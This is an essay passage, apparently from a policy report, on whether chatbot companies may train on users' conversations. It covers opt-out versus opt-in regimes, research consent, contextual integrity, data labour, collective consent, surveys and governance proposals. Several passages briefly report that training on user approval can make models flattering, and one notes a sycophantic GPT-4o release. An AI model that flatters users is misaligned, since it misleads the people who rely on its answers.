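| Regime | Volume | Bias | Coverage | Delay | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-out | 448,000 rated conversations a day | Smaller if few people leave | Most consumers, including many who never noticed the setting | None required by the setting itself | Company can delete logs, but trained models keep what they learned |
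| Opt-in | 56,000 a day | Larger if volunteers are unusual | Volunteers only, with few examples of rare subjects | Eight times as long to collect the same number | Same limits, but affects fewer people |
| Recruited panel | Small, with much more feedback per conversation | Depends on whom the company recruits | Can include professionals and other missing groups | Time to recruit and review | Easier to trace and remove contributions before training |
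| Business exclusion | Removes 30 million conversations a day before rating | Unknown, and reweighting can't correct it | No business accounts | Time to find substitutes | No training to reverse |
| 30-day logs, training every 180 days | One-sixth of the total | May favour one season | The last month before each run | Up to 30 days before training | Users can delete a chat before the run |
| 30-day logs, continuous training | Nearly all of the total | Depends on the permission rule | The whole year | Hours | Little time to withdraw, and later versions may inherit the effect |

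## Whether permission is enough: the ethical arguments

A large chatbot company could ask users for permission to train on their chats and still collect enough ratings to train a reward model. Most companies don't ask. The main moral argument for using chats by default is that it is fair because users' feedback makes models safer for everyone, the burden on each user is small, and anyone who objects can easily opt out. Anthropic used parts of this argument to defend its 2025 policy change, and OpenAI put the first reason into the name of its opt-out switch, "Improve the model for everyone".

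### The case for default use

User feedback improves some behaviour. For example, live use shows developers which harmless messages a safety filter blocks. But training on users' approval can also encourage flattery, and developers can teach models honesty without users' chats. The argument also depends on whether training on users' chats by default makes models safer than training only on volunteers' chats would.

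Defenders' best reply is that volunteers alone would supply complaints much more slowly on rare subjects, such as driving with a tremor, and that correcting bad advice sooner might keep another confused driver off the road. That is a good reason to collect complaints about dangerous advice, but it doesn't justify training on Ruth's letter to the doctor.

Training on user conversations probably does almost no harm to most users, but it could seriously harm a few. If training exposed something serious from one conversation in ten million, a company that trained on 56 million a day would cause about 2,000 such exposures a year. The images that OpenAI's agents posted online show that the risk is real, and Mills calls that leak the first publicly known case of the company's agents mishandling user data. Users also have a lot to lose, since 32% of AI users in DuckDuckGo's survey had told a chatbot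 something they had kept from a friend, relative, colleague, doctor or therapist.

A company can reply that training adds little risk because it already stores chats to provide a chat history. This is fair if the training data is as well protected as the history. But the images leaked from OpenAI's internal training and testing systems, and they would not have been there if the company had used them only to answer people.

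OpenAI's *Privacy designed with intelligence* presents the opt-out as a way of reinforcing "user agency and control", but Denis has no setting to change. Users who have one can change it in seconds if they know about it. However, 53% of respondents in DuckDuckGo's survey didn't know or weren't sure that most chatbots train on conversations by default.

As defenders of opt-out can point out, opt-in leaves out people who would gladly have contributed but never got round to it. That mistake is less serious than including people who are unwilling, because a company can ask a willing person again next month but may never be able to remove an unwilling person's chat from a trained model.

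Even if all three premises were true, default use would be fair only if people owed a small contribution to something that benefits them. Ruth gets better answers because earlier users gave feedback, so a defender of default use could call her a free rider if she refused to give any. But companies don't require a contribution from everyone who benefits. King and colleagues describe a "two-tiered system" in which businesses get more privacy than the public. A law firm also gains from consumers' feedback, yet its chats stay out of training by default. Ruth's chats contain other people's secrets too, so the usual reason for excluding a firm's chats, that they contain such secrets, would also apply to hers.

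### Consent in research

Researchers who experiment on people normally have to explain the purpose and risks, obtain each person's agreement and submit their plan to an independent committee. The best-known dispute over whether technology companies should do the same concerns an experiment Facebook ran for a week in 2012. Facebook hid some of the cheerful or gloomy posts from nearly 700,000 people's news feeds to see whether the mood of their own posts changed, and it changed very slightly. The researchers published the results in 2014 and treated acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. After widespread criticism, the journal published an expression of concern about whether the study had properly obtained informed consent and let people opt out.

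Facebook changed what people saw, which is different from reusing what they wrote, and chatbot companies do both. Meta ran an experiment like Facebook's when it compared three chatbots trained to different degrees to attract heart reactions. Turning off training wouldn't necessarily keep Ruth out of such an experiment, because the setting controls how the company uses her chats, not which version of the model answers her.

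Companies can fairly argue that testing a change on a few people is safer than releasing it to everyone untested, but this does not justify avoiding independent review. American rules on ethics review mainly cover federally funded research, so a company can usually run such tests without review.

By research standards, Ruth should know before she presses thumbs-down that doing so releases the whole conversation, and she should be able to refuse. Denis should be asked for consent too, but a committee can waive consent for research on existing records if the risk is minimal and asking everyone is impractical. A committee might therefore allow training on the driving complaint with anything that could identify Denis removed. A chatbot company that makes the same decision by itself has an interest in the outcome.

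### Whether the information fits its setting

Under the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, a flow of information respects privacy if it fits the norms of the setting in which people shared the information. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) lists five things to examine: the type of information, the person it concerns, the sender, the recipient and the conditions under which it passes between them. If Ruth describes Denis's tremor to his doctor, and the doctor consults a colleague, the information still serves Denis's care. If the doctor tells an advertiser the same facts, they no longer serve that purpose.

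It is harder to say which norms apply to a chatbot. People confide in it as they might in a doctor, but IAPP's *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI* points out that they have no protection like professional secrecy. A company could argue that training will become a norm of the setting as users come to expect it, but under Nissenbaum's theory a new practice is also judged by whether it serves the setting's purposes. Doctors learn from past patients, so using Ruth's complaint to improve advice about driving could be acceptable with Denis's identity removed, but using it to make people spend longer with the chatbot would not be.

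Tran and colleagues tested which of these features matter to people. They showed 300 American ChatGPT users 30 short scenarios each, in which somebody received their conversations. The scenarios varied the recipient, purpose, subject and safeguards, and participants rated how appropriate each use was from 0 to 100. The average rating was 37.6. Not informing people lowered the rating by about 4 points, keeping identifying details lowered it by 2, and not anonymising the chats lowered it by a little over 1. It made no detectable difference whether the recipient was a hospital or a big technology company, or whether the purpose was training AI, advertising or fighting terrorism.

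This counts against the argument that a good purpose makes training acceptable. But the scenarios described *sharing* conversations with a recipient, and respondents may have found this so objectionable that the purpose hardly mattered. The results don't clearly support opt-in either, because respondents rated telling people about the collection almost as highly as asking for their consent in advance. The consent scenario said that the company had asked but didn't say whether the person had agreed. Even with every safeguard, the typical rating was below the neutral point of 50.

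### Feedback as unpaid work

Some critics see training on chats as a problem of pay. *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) quotes a definition of data labour as "activities that produce digital records useful for capital generation", and includes work that people do without realising it. Ruth's corrections to the letter would count, even though she made them only to improve it.

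*Personalisation within bounds* (2023) compares giving feedback to writing product reviews and warns that it can become volunteer labour for a company's profit. Wikipedia's editors are also unpaid, but they know they are contributing, and anyone can use the result for free. Chatbot users know much less about what they contribute to. ChatGPT's thumbs-down menu offers reasons such as "Not factually correct", but *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) observes that users can't tell how their answers reach the designers.

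Ruth gets a free chatbot in return, and she would have edited the letter anyway, so her contribution took no extra time. These are good objections to paying her an hourly wage. They are weaker objections to giving her some share of the value, because developers pay annotators for similar judgements, and ChatGPT Plus subscribers have training on by default even though they pay for the service.

Under this account, Denis has no claim to payment because he did no work, even though his illness makes the conversation useful.

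### Data that affects other people

*From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) argues that individual consent fails partly because data about one person often reveals something about others and harms can fall on whole groups. Denis is a clear example. A model trained on many conversations like Ruth's could also affect people with tremors who have never used a chatbot, for instance if it learned to treat tremors as a reason not to drive.

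On this view, the people affected should decide together, so neither Ruth's agreement nor a payment to her is enough. But a group can approve something that one of its members finds intolerable. Even if most people were happy to share health conversations, Denis could have good reasons to refuse.

The four accounts all count against a little-known default, but they disagree about what would put it right.

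| Account | Ruth agrees after a clear notice | The company removes identifying details but asks nobody | The company pays Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research consent | Enough for her data, but not for Denis's | Possibly, with a committee's approval | Enough only if she is free to refuse |
| Contextual integrity | Only if the training suits the setting | Possibly, if the aim is better health advice | No, because payment doesn't change the setting |
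| Unpaid work | No, she still gets no share | No | Yes, on fair terms |
| Collective control | No, because it affects others too | No, because others still have no say | No |

The ethical arguments conflict most over payment. Paying Ruth could settle her complaint about unpaid work, but it could also give her a reason to disclose more about her father, Denis. Removing Denis's details protects him better than paying Ruth does, so it should come first.

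### Agreeing to the use but not the aim

Suppose Ruth willingly lets the company train on her thumbs-down. The company could use it to teach the model to discuss reaction times and medical checks before recommending a professional. It could also teach the model to stop recommending professionals, or to give whichever answer gets fewer complaints. Ruth might want the first and be horrified by the others. Her permission covers the conversation, but the company chooses the alignment objective, often after she has agreed. The people who sent hearts to Meta's chatbot likewise had no say in how heavily Meta weighted the hearts.

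Training also affects people who opt out, because they still talk to a chatbot shaped by other people's ratings. Few people rate replies, whether the rule is opt-in or opt-out. Opt-in gives people more control over their own chats, but it can leave an even smaller group deciding how the chatbot treats everyone.

For matters of taste, such as whether replies should be brief, a company could reasonably answer that every product reflects some customers' preferences more than others' and that dissatisfied users can leave. That answer is much less convincing for advice about whether Denis can drive safely, because Ruth may not notice that the advice has become worse, and other drivers can't opt out of the consequences.

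Companies can reduce the problem by letting people choose their own style of reply, so that one group's tastes affect other groups less. They can also prevent ratings from changing standards such as honesty, and survey people who refuse to let their data be used for training about what they want. None of these measures requires Ruth to give up her right to refuse in order to have a say.

### What the public thinks

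Few surveys cover chat logs specifically. In November 2026, YouGov polled about 1,000 adults in each of six EU countries. Between 73% and 87%, depending on the country, opposed companies training AI on personal data without asking first, even if people could opt out later. Palstra (2026) reports these results in *YouGov poll shows overwhelming majority of Europeans do not want Big Tech*, written for the campaign group that commissioned the poll. The group has a clear interest in the result, and the question covered personal data in general, but the majorities are large.

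In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) asked members of the public and AI practitioners whether companies should be able to train on public data without the explicit consent of copyright holders. Only 4% of the public were in favour, compared with 31% of practitioners, although most practitioners were also opposed. The 2025 survey recruited participants partly through university email lists and Reddit, and included 212 members of the public and 76 practitioners after filtering. It can't show what either group thinks about training on private conversations, but it gives developers a reason not to assume that users share their views.

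People accept some uses of their chats. Participants in Tran and colleagues' study were, on average, willing to give a chatbot access to their chat history in return for more personal answers (62.9 out of 100), but unwilling to give it access to their email (16.6). Using someone's history to improve their own answers is different from using it to train a model for everyone, so this willingness doesn't show support for training by default. Continued use of chatbots doesn't show support either, because so many people don't know about the default.

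### Panels, trusts, reviews and reports

Kyi and colleagues propose "consent assemblies", modelled on the citizens' assemblies that have advised governments on subjects such as abortion and climate policy. Organisers of citizens' assemblies typically invite 10,000 to 30,000 randomly chosen people, then select 30 to 200 of those who accept so that the group resembles the population. A consent assembly would hear from companies, regulators and privacy groups before deciding whether to allow a use of data and on what conditions. It would consider one purpose at a time, because holding a separate assembly for every company would take too long.

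An assembly could include people like Denis, whom no chatbot setting covers. It could also decide questions that individual consent handles badly, such as how much weight approval should have in training. Anthropic and OpenAI have worked with assemblies on what the public wants from AI, but the consent assembly is still only a design, and under the GDPR a panel couldn't consent on Ruth's behalf. An assembly would work best as an extra limit on the company, with each person still free to refuse. Kyi and colleagues also suggest balancing the membership by attitudes to privacy and letting vulnerable groups decide some questions for themselves, which would reduce the risk that a majority less worried about privacy overrides them.

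In 2019, Sylvie Delacroix and Neil Lawrence proposed data trusts, in which people would pool their legal rights over data under a trustee with a continuing duty to act in their interests. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) similarly recommends that communities pool data and negotiate its use. Workplace bargaining offers precedents. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes how the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA won rules on consent and pay for digital replicas of its members.

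Chatbot users are scattered, so they can't easily strike together as actors can, and a company would hardly notice if a few thousand withdrew their chats. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that collective action will be hard to organise, and that better ways of valuing data wouldn't by themselves correct the imbalance of power. A trust is more promising for people whose data is scarce. For example, a Parkinson's association could offer carefully edited conversations from patients and carers, on condition that the developer used them only to improve health advice.

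Experiments that change how a chatbot treats people, such as tests that reward emotional approval or change health advice, should get outside ethics review. Reviewing every minor interface change would waste time. Reviewers could ask what harm the company expects, how it would detect that harm and when it would stop. They would also need the power to delay a launch, because OpenAI released its flattering version of GPT-4o despite its own testers' doubts.

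Public reporting is the easiest of these proposals to introduce, and the others depend on it, because a panel or a trustee can't judge a use of data that the company hasn't described. King and colleagues suggest a privacy version of the Transparency Hub, a website where Anthropic publishes information about its models. In a useful report, a company would state how many conversations it used, what it trained the model to maximise, how much weight it gave to approval and what became worse as a result. Companies may object that this would reveal trade secrets or help people manipulate the ratings. Publishing after a model's release would reduce both risks, and Meta's researchers have already disclosed such details about training on hearts.
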